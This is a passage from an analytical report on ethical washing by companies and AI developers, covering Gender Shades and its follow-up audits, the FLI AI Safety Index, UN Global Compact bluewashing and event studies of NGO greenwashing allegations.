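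Coppi adds that Karim never got beyond a prototype and followed fixed rules, although Madianou had described it as using a form of AI. If Coppi is right, calling it AI was also misleading. But Karim was also an attempt to help people who had very few therapists, and a failed pilot is not in itself evidence of washing. UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, did what critics should want when it tested a chatbot it had developed with Facebook for its office in Jordan and withdrew it after the pilot exposed legal and data protection problems.

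### Who decides what counts as good?

Companies and UN bodies often group such projects under the label "AI for good". Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, thinks they should abandon it. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, she argued that hunger and violence against women are political problems that technology cannot solve. She said the label helps companies deflect criticism while they supply technology for war. She wants governments to demand evidence that AI projects bring the benefits claimed for them, and to support small community projects that make no grand claims.

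The demand for evidence is the strongest part of this critique, and it applies to the community projects too. Birhane says these projects do excellent work but gives no measurements in the interview. The argument that technology can't solve political problems is weaker than it seems, because a flood forecast can save lives without ending poverty. On the charge about war, Coppi reports that an internal Microsoft review confirmed in 2025 that an Israeli intelligence unit had stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on the company's cloud services. Microsoft then withdrew some of the unit's services. This supports the charge of misconduct but doesn't show that Microsoft's humanitarian projects failed.

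Birhane was due to make this case on 8 July 2025 in a keynote at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, organises. She had submitted her slides a week earlier. In Birhane (2025), *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, she recounts that organisers told her two hours before the talk to change it substantially or withdraw. She removed references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and replaced "genocide" with "war crimes". She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that she also cut a slide about Meta's alleged use of illegally downloaded data.

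Birhane refused to remove a slide reading "No AI for War Crimes", which showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. By her account, the organisers suggested adding hundreds of other logos so that the slide would not single those companies out. They then told her to withdraw, but changed their minds about ten minutes later, and she gave the talk with the slide. The official video is missing the first five or six minutes, and she says nobody has explained why. She later accepted an invitation to give the uncensored version at MozFest, according to *Abeba Birhane*, an episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe.

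Nearly all of this comes from Birhane, but she published both sets of slides, and the ITU has not contradicted her. It told Coda Story that speakers were welcome to share their personal views, and did not deny demanding cuts. The organisers' reasons are less clear. Birhane blames the industry's influence and notes that 37 of the 82 main-stage speakers came from companies, against five from universities and three from civil society groups. That imbalance affected which views the audience heard, but it isn't evidence that a sponsor asked for anything, and the organisers may have been just as worried about offending governments.

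### Do companies that sign up to UN principles behave better?

The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, lets companies pledge support for principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. To join, a company needs only a letter from its chief executive. It must then report its progress each year, but the Compact doesn't verify the reports. Critics call the result bluewashing, after the UN's blue flag.

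In *“Bluewashing” the Firm?* (2014), Berliner and Prakash tested whether membership changed anything. They followed 2,950 American companies, 42 of them members, from 2000 to 2010. Their data came from a ratings firm that marked each company yes or no on a list of "strengths" and "concerns". Most strengths were cheap to acquire, such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy. The concerns, which included hazardous waste, heavy emissions and labour abuses, cost more to fix.

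A simple comparison of members with non-members would mislead, because the companies that joined already had more strengths and more concerns than the rest. Berliner and Prakash therefore compared changes:

effect of joining = (members' change after joining) − (non-members' change over the same period)

By this method, joining added about 1.1 strengths out of nine and about 0.5 concerns out of eleven, which is a large increase in concerns given that 83% of the companies had none. The results were in the same direction when Berliner and Prakash matched each member with five non-members of similar size and profit. In one version of the analysis, the increase in strengths was no longer statistically significant.

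Berliner and Prakash conclude that members enjoyed the goodwill while avoiding the costly work. That would explain why raters' concerns about members did not fall, but not why they rose. Some of the ratings may reflect bad publicity as well as bad conduct. The labour concern, for example, records "major recent controversies", and a company that advertises its principles may attract more of those. Berliner and Prakash found no sign that raters scrutinised members more closely, but that check could not control for fixed differences between companies. The study also covers only large American firms, and the Compact has since tightened its reporting deadlines. The study is good evidence that outsiders could learn little about a company's conduct from its membership, but weaker evidence that joining made companies behave worse.

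Georg Kell, then the Compact's director, said in 2010 that it "does not make judgments" and deliberately kept its entry requirements low so that companies with serious problems could join and learn. This is a reasonable purpose, but it means membership can't also be a mark of good behaviour. Outside checks may help. Berliner and Prakash cite research finding that members of Responsible Care, a voluntary scheme in the chemical industry, began to pollute less than non-members after the scheme introduced independent monitoring.

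### Why aid is harder to check than emissions

Berliner and Prakash could run their test because a ratings firm had scored the same companies for years. Nobody keeps comparable scores for what technology does in refugee camps. Some of Coppi's interviewees said that the sector had recorded no concrete harms from AI, and others replied that nobody was systematically looking for them. There is also no agreed unit of help, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere. To measure the benefit of a chatbot, a researcher would need to know what its users would have done without it.

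The people who know most about whether the help worked are usually far from those who read the agency's press release. They may have no phone, speak another language or depend on the agency for food. Madianou found that people in the Philippines who criticised the aid effort in private would not do so in public, because local custom required gratitude.

The aid agency could also say whether the company's claims are true, but it may depend on the company's free software and need good results to show its donors. Its contract may also forbid it to talk. Coppi found that even the most influential agencies felt uneasy about risks from product updates, often because of contract terms and non-disclosure agreements. An outside critic may therefore be unable to find out what the company promised, let alone whether it delivered.

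### What an aid agency could ask before it buys

Aid agencies could check many of these claims themselves, since they can refuse to sign a contract. Coppi, whose report draws on 70 interviews, describes a rule from European environmental guidance that an agency could adapt for technology. The agency would set minimum standards on human rights and humanitarian principles and compare prices only among suppliers that met them, so a cheap or free product could not win on price alone. It could also require an independent audit and a contract that limits what the supplier does with the agency's data.

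A check of a supplier at signing soon goes out of date. The International Rescue Committee announced an education partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, less than two years before OpenAI agreed to supply the US Department of War. X2AI, by then renamed Cass, also provided an American eating disorders charity with a scripted chatbot called Tessa. An upgrade added generative AI, and the bot began giving potentially harmful answers. Cass said its contract allowed the change, while the charity said nobody had told it. Coppi therefore wants agencies to keep monitoring suppliers and to reassess a purchase after any significant update. Coppi also asks whether agencies could jointly resist non-disclosure agreements. Doing so would let outsiders check suppliers' claims too.

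Many agencies would struggle to do this. Their purchasing teams are short of money and technical skills, and several interviewees thought that more forms would add work without making anyone safer. Staff also bypass the process. Coppi cites a survey of 2,500 aid workers in which 93% had tried AI tools, but only 8% of organisations had formally adopted them. Coppi concludes that careful buying can't replace legal protection, because even a large agency has little power over the biggest technology companies.

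## How is a public accusation made credible?

Critics who can't see a company's records can sometimes test its products. The best-known example in AI is Gender Shades, an audit of facial analysis software that Joy Buolamwini, of the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru published in February 2018. They ran photographs of faces through products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, and counted how often each product got the person's gender wrong. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, the error rate for light-skinned men was never above 0.8%. For darker-skinned women, it was 20.8% with one product and more than 34% with the other two.

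Gender Shades measured faults in products and did not accuse any company of ethical washing, so Buolamwini and Gebru did not need to show that any company had promised equal accuracy. A critic who alleges ethical washing must also find the promise and show that it misleads. The measurement is usually harder too. Anyone could pay to use these products, and their errors were obvious, whereas nobody can pay to see how a company decided to release a model. But the way Buolamwini and Gebru chose their evidence, named the companies and warned them in advance would suit almost any accusation.

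### How the audit worked

Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told the US House of Representatives that facial analysis software had failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. A company could blame a single failure like that on the lighting, so she needed a proper test. The usual collections of face photographs were little help, because only 5% to 36% of the faces in the seven her testimony lists were darker-skinned. Suppose that darker-skinned women make up 5% of a collection, and a product gets a third of them wrong and everyone else right. Those errors lower its overall accuracy by less than two percentage points, so its maker can truthfully advertise a score of 98%.

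Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from more than 1,200 photographs of members of parliament in six countries. About 45% of the faces were women's and 46% were darker-skinned. A dermatologic surgeon helped sort them by skin type on a six-point scale that doctors use to judge sunburn risk. This made it harder to argue that the researchers had sorted the faces to suit their case. They then compared four groups: darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men. A critic of safety claims can design a test the same way, starting from what the company's own tests leave out. If a company says its model refuses dangerous requests but has published results only in English, the critic can test it in other languages.

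The audit named all three companies it covered. An anonymous result puts no company under pressure, and a single named company can complain that its rivals are just as bad. When several companies appear in the same table, each has to worry that another will fix the problem first.

The researchers were also independent of the companies when they did the work. Gebru was then a graduate student at Stanford. By the time the paper came out, she had a post at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's product had made the fewest errors on darker-skinned women. A competitor could have used this to question the results, but MIT's announcement of them mentioned her new job, so nobody could claim to have uncovered it.

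On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent all three companies the paper with the company names removed. IBM replied on the day it received the results, according to the trade site AI News. On 9 February 2018, 52 days later, The New York Times reported the results with the names included, and the researchers presented them at a conference on 24 February. When the study came out, Buolamwini also presented IBM's results for an updated product and linked to them.

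Coordinated disclosure means telling the criticised firm privately, giving it a fixed time to respond, then publishing with names. The practice comes from computer security, where a private warning lets a company repair a flaw before criminals learn of it. A misleading ethical claim usually poses no such danger, but the warning is still useful because the company may know something that proves the critic wrong. The deadline stops the company from delaying publication forever. A warning also gives the company time to delete the claim or prepare its publicity, so the critic should save the evidence first.

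### What the companies did next

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, of the University of Toronto, and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018. For each product they compared the group it served worst with the group it served best:

error rate for a group = faces classified wrongly / faces classified

gap = highest group error rate − lowest group error rate

All three companies had released new versions, and all three had narrowed the gap.

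| Company | Days from private notice to new version | Gap in May 2017 (points) | Gap in August 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Microsoft | 189 | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 190 | 33.7 | 3.6 |

Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, although every product's error rate was still highest for them. The figures exclude faces that a product failed to detect, so failing to detect Buolamwini's face would not have raised a product's error rate.

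The retest also provided a check on the companies' own statements, which is the closest this work came to checking an ethical claim. Biometric Update reported Microsoft's claim that it had cut errors for people with darker skin by a factor of up to 20. Raji and Buolamwini's figures for darker-skinned women show a cut by a factor of about 14, which is broadly consistent given that Microsoft used different photographs. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%. Megvii had made no public comment on whether it would improve its product, according to Fortune (2018), yet the gap in its error rates shrank by 30 percentage points.

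### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that Gender Shades had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. This suggests that companies fix a problem only when critics name them, but estimating the effect of naming would require comparing changes between the named and unnamed companies. Berliner and Prakash used this method of comparing changes between groups to study members of the UN Global Compact.

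Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos on these photographs in 2017, so nobody knows how much they improved. If Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women was 50% in 2017, Amazon improved by almost 19 points without being named, slightly more than IBM did, but if the rate was 31%, Amazon did not improve.

In February 2018 IBM scientist Ruchir Puri told MIT News that the company had been working on its new model for "roughly eight to nine months" and that it was not specifically a response to the paper. If so, IBM started months before it received the private notice, and the audit can at most have hastened the release or influenced the final checks. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose the unnamed companies at random. They picked Amazon because police used its product, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the audit. Press coverage may have pushed both companies to improve too, in which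 case a comparison with them would understate the effect of the audit.

Still, all three named companies improved, and they improved most for the group that the audit had singled out. Amazon had the money and staff to do the same, but its results in 2018 looked like its competitors' results from a year earlier. The audit probably sped up the improvements, but the size of its effect is unknown. Five companies is also a very small sample compared with the 1,211 campaign allegations in one study of public criticism. A future auditor could get better evidence with little extra effort by testing more companies than she plans to name and keeping the extra results private as a baseline, but she would then be withholding evidence of a fault from the people it affects.

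### Amazon's attack on the follow-up

When the follow-up appeared in January 2019, Wood, then general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, called the paper and an accompanying news article "misleading". He argued that facial analysis, which guesses traits such as gender, is a separate tool from facial recognition, which matches a face to a person. In a statement carried by ChannelX (2019), he added that the researchers had not given the confidence levels they used and that Amazon could not reproduce their results. Amazon also told VentureBeat that it had tested an updated version and found "no difference" in accuracy between ethnic groups.

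Buolamwini answered the criticisms within days in *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing* (2019). About 45 researchers later defended her work in an open letter, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had recently won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The researchers replied to Wood that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other" (O'Brien, 2019, *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*).

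Amazon was right that classifying gender and matching faces are different tasks, and some of the publicity had blurred them. The New York Times had headlined its 2018 article "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", although Gender Shades had tested only gender classification. *Note to Press* (2019), from the American technology think tank ITIF, made the same complaint about coverage of the follow-up, while accepting that some products worked less well on darker and female faces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms, mostly on matching faces. In one-to-one matching, it found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. This supports the researchers' concern that face matching would have similar disparities, though it doesn't show how well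 Amazon's product matched faces.

The complaint about confidence levels was weaker. The researchers had treated every product alike, accepting whichever of the two answers it rated more likely. On those terms Microsoft's product misclassified 1.5% of darker-skinned women and Amazon's misclassified 31%, so the choice of threshold can't easily explain the difference. A higher threshold can exclude the difficult faces from a product's results, as IBM's figure had shown. Reporting results at several thresholds would still have been useful, since customers may use different ones. Raji and Buolamwini agreed that later audits should take this into account.

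The complaint about reproducing the results reflects a trade-off. The researchers had not given their photographs to any company, which made it harder for companies to tune a product to the test but also meant that Amazon could not rerun the test on the same images. The paper did explain how to build a similar collection, and IBM had done so. Amazon's updated version may well have been better, but Amazon was asking the public to trust its own test of its own product. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, published by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, announced the release of the products' original answers and said the photographs would stay private because data protection law now covers many of them. Outsiders can use those answers to check the arithmetic, but they can't repeat the whole experiment.

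### Scorecards and the AI Safety Index

Most questions about AI safety are harder to test than whether a photograph shows a man or a woman, so some critics instead publish a scorecard, which grades several firms on the same criteria and relies more on judgement. The most prominent one for AI is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. FLI's stated aims for the Index include "creating reputational pressure" on companies to improve.

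The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The risk assessment area includes how companies test for dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders take part. The current harms area includes benchmark scores, privacy, past incidents and military use. The other four areas are safety frameworks, plans for controlling far more powerful AI ("existential safety" in the Index), governance (including whistleblower protection) and information sharing.

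FLI's staff collected evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. The experts included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode. FLI converted the grades to numbers on the American scale, on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. It averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas with equal weight.

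| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
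| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The broad tiers are more informative than the exact order. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by a hundredth of a point, which is meaningless when only a handful of people are grading. The experts could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked, and FLI keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far they disagreed. Scores from different years are also only roughly comparable, because FLI has added companies and indicators since the 2024 edition. In that edition, Anthropic scored 2.13 and Meta 0.65, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*.

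### Does the Index reward paperwork?

A company can improve its grade by publishing more documents, whether or not it becomes safer. In two of the six areas, safety frameworks and information sharing, the grade depends mostly on what a company publishes, signs or says. One indicator gives credit for answering FLI's own survey. Companies with no safety framework still got a little credit for signing general commitments, which one expert dismissed as "generic".

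A rough recalculation from the published letter grades shows that leaving those two areas out lowers each of the top four companies by only about 0.2 points and keeps them in the same order. But the other areas also depend heavily on what companies disclose. Future of Life Institute staff say that they cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which they call a significant limitation. It is especially serious for investigating safetywashing, because a company could get a good grade by lying convincingly in its reports. Relying on disclosure would also give a bad grade to a company that does good work but says little about it.

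The experts did consider conduct where they had evidence of it. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticising the company. xAI failed on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors. Even so, averaging can hide a serious problem in one area from readers who see only the overall C+. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, pointed out that top-ranked Anthropic was facing questions about whether the US military had used its technology in an attack that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system. The experts criticised the company's military work but still gave it the highest grade for current harms.

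Another approach is to grade what models do. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The models differed widely, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. Such tests can show how a model behaves when it works on its own, which the Index's review of documents can't, but they can't show who inside a company has the power to stop a release.

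The Index is therefore good evidence of what companies have disclosed and promised, and of what informed critics think of those disclosures and promises, but weak evidence that any company's products are safe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) likewise told business readers that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

### Rules for a credible accusation

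Critics can make an accusation more credible by quoting the company's exact words, with the date and a saved copy. Otherwise the company can say the critic has misrepresented it, and readers can't judge for themselves. One of the experts behind the Index complained of "safety-washing" by companies that were "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences on the largest risks were marginal. The complaint may be fair, but as published it names no company and quotes no advertisement, so no company has to answer it. The Index's finding that four named companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause was much more specific, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) opened with it.

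To be credible, an accuser has to show what the company did alongside what it claimed, and cite a source that readers can check. The conduct and the claim have to be about the same thing. OpenAI told Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". That is a reason to criticise how OpenAI tests its models, but it would be evidence of ethical washing only if the company had given people the impression that the testing came before that use.

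Critics make an accusation more credible by stating how confident they are and separating what they measured from what they inferred. Gender Shades measured errors in guessing gender. The claim that police systems would also misidentify people was an inference, and Amazon concentrated its attack on it. A critic who labels an inference as one can lose that part of the argument without losing the rest. If the evidence also fits an innocent explanation, it is better for the critic to mention it before the company does.

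An accusation is more credible when it doesn't guess at motives, which critics can rarely prove and don't need to. Once a critic calls a company cynical, the company can talk about its sincerity instead of the facts. Unproved allegations of deliberate deceit also carry a greater risk of a defamation suit.

An accusation is more credible if the critic asks the company for a reply before publishing, gives it a deadline, and prints the substance of what it says. Companies had 52 days before the Gender Shades results appeared in the press, which was reasonable for a technical study, but a few days may be enough for a question about one sentence on a website. The reply can reveal a mistake before publication or provide further evidence for the accusation. FLI's survey partly serves this purpose, although asking a company for information is not the same as letting it respond to a draft verdict.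 A critic may reasonably skip the warning if it would expose a confidential source or if people are in immediate danger.

An accusation is more credible when critics disclose who pays them and whether they compete with the company. This matters a great deal in AI, where many of the people best able to judge a developer work or have worked for its rivals. Readers who learn of an interest later will wonder what else the critic left out, even though the interest does not make the accusation false. FLI, for example, launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, and its Index gives credit to companies that endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could oppose that policy and still be careful, so readers should know that FLI has taken a side.

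Critics should correct their mistakes openly, dating each correction and leaving the old wording visible. If they attack companies for quietly rewriting promises, they can't quietly rewrite their own reports. Even small errors matter because a company can use them to cast doubt on the rest of a report. For example, the full text of the Future of Life Institute's Index gives OpenAI a C+ in one sentence, while its tables give a C. The C appears to be right, since a C+ starts at 2.3 and OpenAI scored 2.28. The institute's staff invite corrections by email, and this error would be easy to fix.

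## Does public criticism change firms' behaviour on environmental and social claims?

Three companies improved their products after Gender Shades named them, but that is too small a sample to show what public criticism usually achieves. There is much more evidence on environmental and social claims, because campaign groups have been accusing companies of making misleading ones for decades. *The Value of NGO Activism* (Brendel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,211 such allegations, made by 329 campaign groups against 286 listed companies between 2011 and 2022.

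On average, the accused companies' shares fell slightly. Companies accused over climate claims also later cut their emissions per dollar of revenue by more than similar companies did. The evidence on share prices is fairly strong, but the evidence on emissions is weaker, and some of the results have changed between versions of the paper.

### Whom do campaigners accuse, and of what?

The researchers took the allegations from the database of SigWatch, a company that monitors campaigns by non-governmental organisations (NGOs). They searched it for terms such as "greenwash" and "false claim", then read every match. They kept only allegations against listed companies that publish sustainability reports.

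Food and drink companies attracted the most criticism. Nestlé faced 77 allegations, Coca-Cola 70 and the snack maker Mondelez 48, compared with 30 for ExxonMobil and 28 for Chevron. Friends of the Earth took part in the most campaigns (120), followed by Greenpeace (93) and the consumer group Foodwatch (79). Nearly half of the allegations concerned American companies.

The most common subjects were climate change (30%), consumer health (22%) and waste (11%). In 36% of cases, the NGO complained that a claim gave a false impression, though it wasn't necessarily incorrect. In another 14%, the company's conduct contradicted a promise, for example by financing a new coal-fired power station after pledging to reach net zero. Only about one in seven allegations was that the company had said something plainly false.

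Most of the disputed claims were aimed at shoppers. Where Brendel and colleagues could tell how the company had made the claim, 25% of allegations concerned labels or packaging, 23% advertisements and 13% public relations campaigns. Only about 1% concerned sustainability or financial reports. An audit of a company's sustainability report would therefore miss most of the claims these campaigners disputed.

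The researchers could identify the NGO's source of information in only 41 campaigns, but more than half of those relied on leaked internal documents.

Campaigners tend to choose large and famous targets. In a wider sample, about 1.8% of companies faced an allegation each year, and a company with twice the assets of another was 0.8 percentage points more likely to face one. Oil and gas companies and heavy emitters were also more likely to be targets. Choosing such companies makes sense for campaigners who want attention, but the effects of campaigns are then harder to measure, because large, famous polluters differ from other companies in many ways.

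### How much does an accusation cost shareholders?

An event study measures how much a company's share price moves around the time of some news, beyond the movement of the market as a whole. Brendel and colleagues looked at three trading days, from the day before each allegation to the day after:

abnormal return = return on the company's shares − return on its home stock market

The average abnormal return across the 1,121 allegations with usable share prices was −0.34%, the same as if a company's shares fell by 1% while the market fell by 0.66%. For a company worth $50 billion, that is a loss of $170 million. Allowing for chance, the true average loss for a company of that size is probably between $80 million and $260 million.

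The company might not notice the loss, even though it sounds large. Three-day returns in the sample had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a chief executive couldn't distinguish the effect of one allegation from a few days of ordinary trading. About a quarter of the accused companies beat the market by roughly 1% or more. For comparison, an earlier study found an average fall of 1.58% on news that a company had been charged with breaking environmental law.

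The fall in share price also varied widely with the kind of allegation. Using a standard list of the issues that affect profits in each industry, the researchers found that shares fell about 0.6 percentage points further when an environmental allegation concerned a listed issue. About 38% of the allegations were of this kind. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that shares fell by 0.7% to 0.8% after these allegations and by about 0.1% or less after the rest. Social allegations, such as those about consumer health, caused no additional fall even when the issue was financially important.

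Share prices began to fall about two days before the recorded date of the allegation. The news may have leaked, or SigWatch may have recorded some dates late. Prices did not begin to recover over the following ten trading days, so the fall was probably not just a brief panic.

Negative news coverage rose by 14.6%, but from a very low level. That is about one extra article for every 19 allegations, so most allegations apparently got very little attention. The data also can't distinguish independent journalism from coverage that repeats an NGO's press release.

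### Do other event studies agree?

In *What drives stock market reactions to greenwashing?*, Dorfleitner, Eckberg and colleagues (2025) examined 296 greenwashing allegations against large European companies between 2018 and 2023. They found no average effect on share prices that they could distinguish from zero. Over the first 11 trading days, the accused companies' shares did 0.7% better than expected.

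This doesn't contradict the fall of 0.34%, because the European study was too small to detect it. Returns over 11 days varied so much that, with 296 cases, the average has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. Brendel and colleagues had nearly four times as many cases and a much shorter window, which left less time for unrelated news to move the price.

Dorfleitner and colleagues did find larger falls in some groups. The smallest companies, with assets below €5 billion, did about 5 percentage points worse than the others over 11 days. Companies accused of breaking rules or laws did about 4 points worse than companies facing allegations about their operations. But each of these groups contained only about 20 cases, and comparing enough small groups will produce some differences by chance.

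Four researchers independently rated each case from 0 (no greenwashing) to 1 (clear deception), partly on how specific and credible the allegation was. These ratings had no systematic relationship with the share price. The ratings are subjective, but this suggests that a fall in a company's share price is a poor guide to whether the accusation was fair.

Publicity seems to matter more. *The price of carbonwashing*, a study of S&P 500 companies from 2010 to 2023, found no uniform penalty for controversies over climate disclosure. The falls were concentrated in cases that received heavy media attention. Journalists may give more space to the worst cases, so this doesn't prove that the coverage caused the falls. But it fits the other evidence, because if investors react mainly to well-publicised cases and most allegations barely make the news, we should expect a small average fall.

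### Do companies correct the claim?

None of these studies measured whether companies withdraw or correct misleading claims after being called out, which would be the most direct test of whether criticism works. Some individual campaigns have succeeded. INSEAD Knowledge's *How NGO Activism Can Move the Dial for Sustainability* reports that TotalEnergies had to revise its advertising for "climate-neutral" heating oil after a German campaign group objected. But individual cases like this don't show how often campaigns succeed.

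Companies usually did not respond publicly. In an earlier version of their paper, also called *The Value of NGO Activism*, Brendel, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that companies answered in the press in only 10% of cases, resisting the accusation in 6% and conceding at least part of it in 4%. Companies may have changed some of their labels and advertisements without saying so. Researchers could check this, starting with web archives and old packaging.

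### Do accused companies pollute less?

Researchers have better data on emissions. Brendel and colleagues therefore looked at companies accused of making misleading claims about climate change, and measured their emission intensity:

emission intensity = tonnes of greenhouse gas / revenue in millions of dollars

The researchers studied direct emissions, such as those from a company's own furnaces and vehicles, and emissions from the energy it buys. They matched each accused company with up to three others in the same industry, of similar size and with similar emissions the year before, that had never faced such an allegation. They then compared how much the two groups changed, as Berliner and Prakash did with members of the UN Global Compact, using what is called a difference-in-differences design. A simple before-and-after comparison would have counted improvements that were happening anyway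 as effects of the campaigns.

Allegations came in different years, so the researchers built a separate comparison for each year's newly accused companies and then combined them. Each comparison ran from two years before the allegation to two years after it. The main analysis had 119 accused companies and 217 matches.

| Companies compared | Direct emission intensity | Intensity of purchased energy |
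|---|---|---|
| All matched companies | −9.4% | −9.8% |
| Only those with better emissions data | −7.6% | −11.3% |

On these figures, direct emission intensity fell by 8% to 9% more at accused companies than at the companies they were matched with. Studies of laws that force companies to disclose their emissions have found similar reductions, so this would be an impressive result for a campaign that may have cost very little.

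The finding on direct emissions isn't very certain. If campaigns had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large between 5% and 10% of the time, and many researchers would want that figure below 5%. The fall in direct emissions intensity was also clearest in the year after the allegation and had partly faded by the second year. Brendel and colleagues suggest that companies made quick operational changes but didn't go on to buy expensive new equipment. The fall for purchased energy lasted longer, perhaps because a company can switch electricity supplier without rebuilding its factories.

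### Was it the campaign?

The accused companies still differed from their matches in ways that could explain the result. Before the allegation, 90% of them had a target for cutting emissions, compared with 69% of the matches, and they received about three times as much news coverage. The researchers adjusted for whether a company had a target, but not for how ambitious it was. A company with a serious target would have cut its emissions even without the allegation. Campaigners may also choose a company when its customers, regulators and investors are losing patience too, in which case the effects of their pressure would be wrongly attributed to the campaign.

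Several checks make this less likely. The two groups' emissions were not diverging significantly before the allegations. The fall in direct intensity remained when the researchers excluded companies whose assets had shrunk, so selling dirty factories probably doesn't fully explain it. It also appeared among the 85% of accused companies that hadn't launched a decarbonisation programme in the year of the allegation. But for purchased energy, the fall was about a quarter at companies that had launched such a programme and only about 8% at the rest, so the programmes probably account for some of that improvement.

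A company's emissions intensity can also fall without any cut in its emissions. A company that emits 10 million tonnes on revenue of $20 billion has an intensity of 500 tonnes per million dollars. If its revenue rises by 10% and its emissions stay the same, its intensity falls by 9%. Rising revenue is probably not the main explanation here, because the matched companies were in the same industry and would have benefited from many of the same price rises. Accused companies' sales also fell slightly relative to their assets after environmental allegations. But the July 2026 paper gives no results for total emissions, which are what matter for the climate.

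The researchers also did not check whether the allegations were true. They argue that most were probably credible because companies rarely sued over them, but a company may ignore a false accusation to avoid publicising it further. Their results therefore describe what happens after an accusation, whether or not it was justified. If many of the allegations were unfounded, well-founded ones might have larger effects than the average. Alternatively, companies may respond to pressure regardless of who is right, which would be less encouraging.

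### The results that changed

The paper has been through several versions, and two of the findings least flattering to campaigners have dropped out or shrunk.

| Result | 2024 | August 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental disclosure after an environmental allegation | Fell | No longer in the abstract | Not reported |
| Direct emissions after a climate allegation | Fell | Total down 12%, intensity down 8% | Intensity down 8% to 9% |
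| Emissions elsewhere in the supply chain | Not in the abstract | Total up about 25% | Suppliers' intensity up 1% to 2%, possibly by chance |

Brendel, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported in the first version of *The Value of NGOs in ESG* that companies facing environmental allegations later disclosed less environmental information. This would be greenhushing, and a serious drawback of public criticism. The abstract of Revision 1 no longer mentions the finding, and the July 2026 paper includes no test of overall disclosure. The finding may have failed a later check, or the researchers may have cut it to make room for something else. Until somebody publishes the test again, the finding is best treated as unconfirmed rather than disproved.

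In the August 2025 version, Brendel and colleagues concluded that accused companies had cancelled out their reductions by moving emissions into their supply chains, because the percentage rise in supply-chain emissions was about as large as the percentage falls in direct and purchased-energy emissions added together. But percentages of different quantities don't cancel out. If a company emitted 10 million tonnes directly, 2 million through purchased energy and 40 million elsewhere in its supply chain, cuts of 12% and 10% in the first two would save 1.4 million tonnes, while a 25% rise in the third would add 10 million. Taken literally, the 2025 result meant that criticism had greatly increased total emissions.

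A few press releases are unlikely to have made companies pollute more. The accused companies may have begun to report their supply-chain emissions more fully, which would have raised the figures without any increase in pollution.

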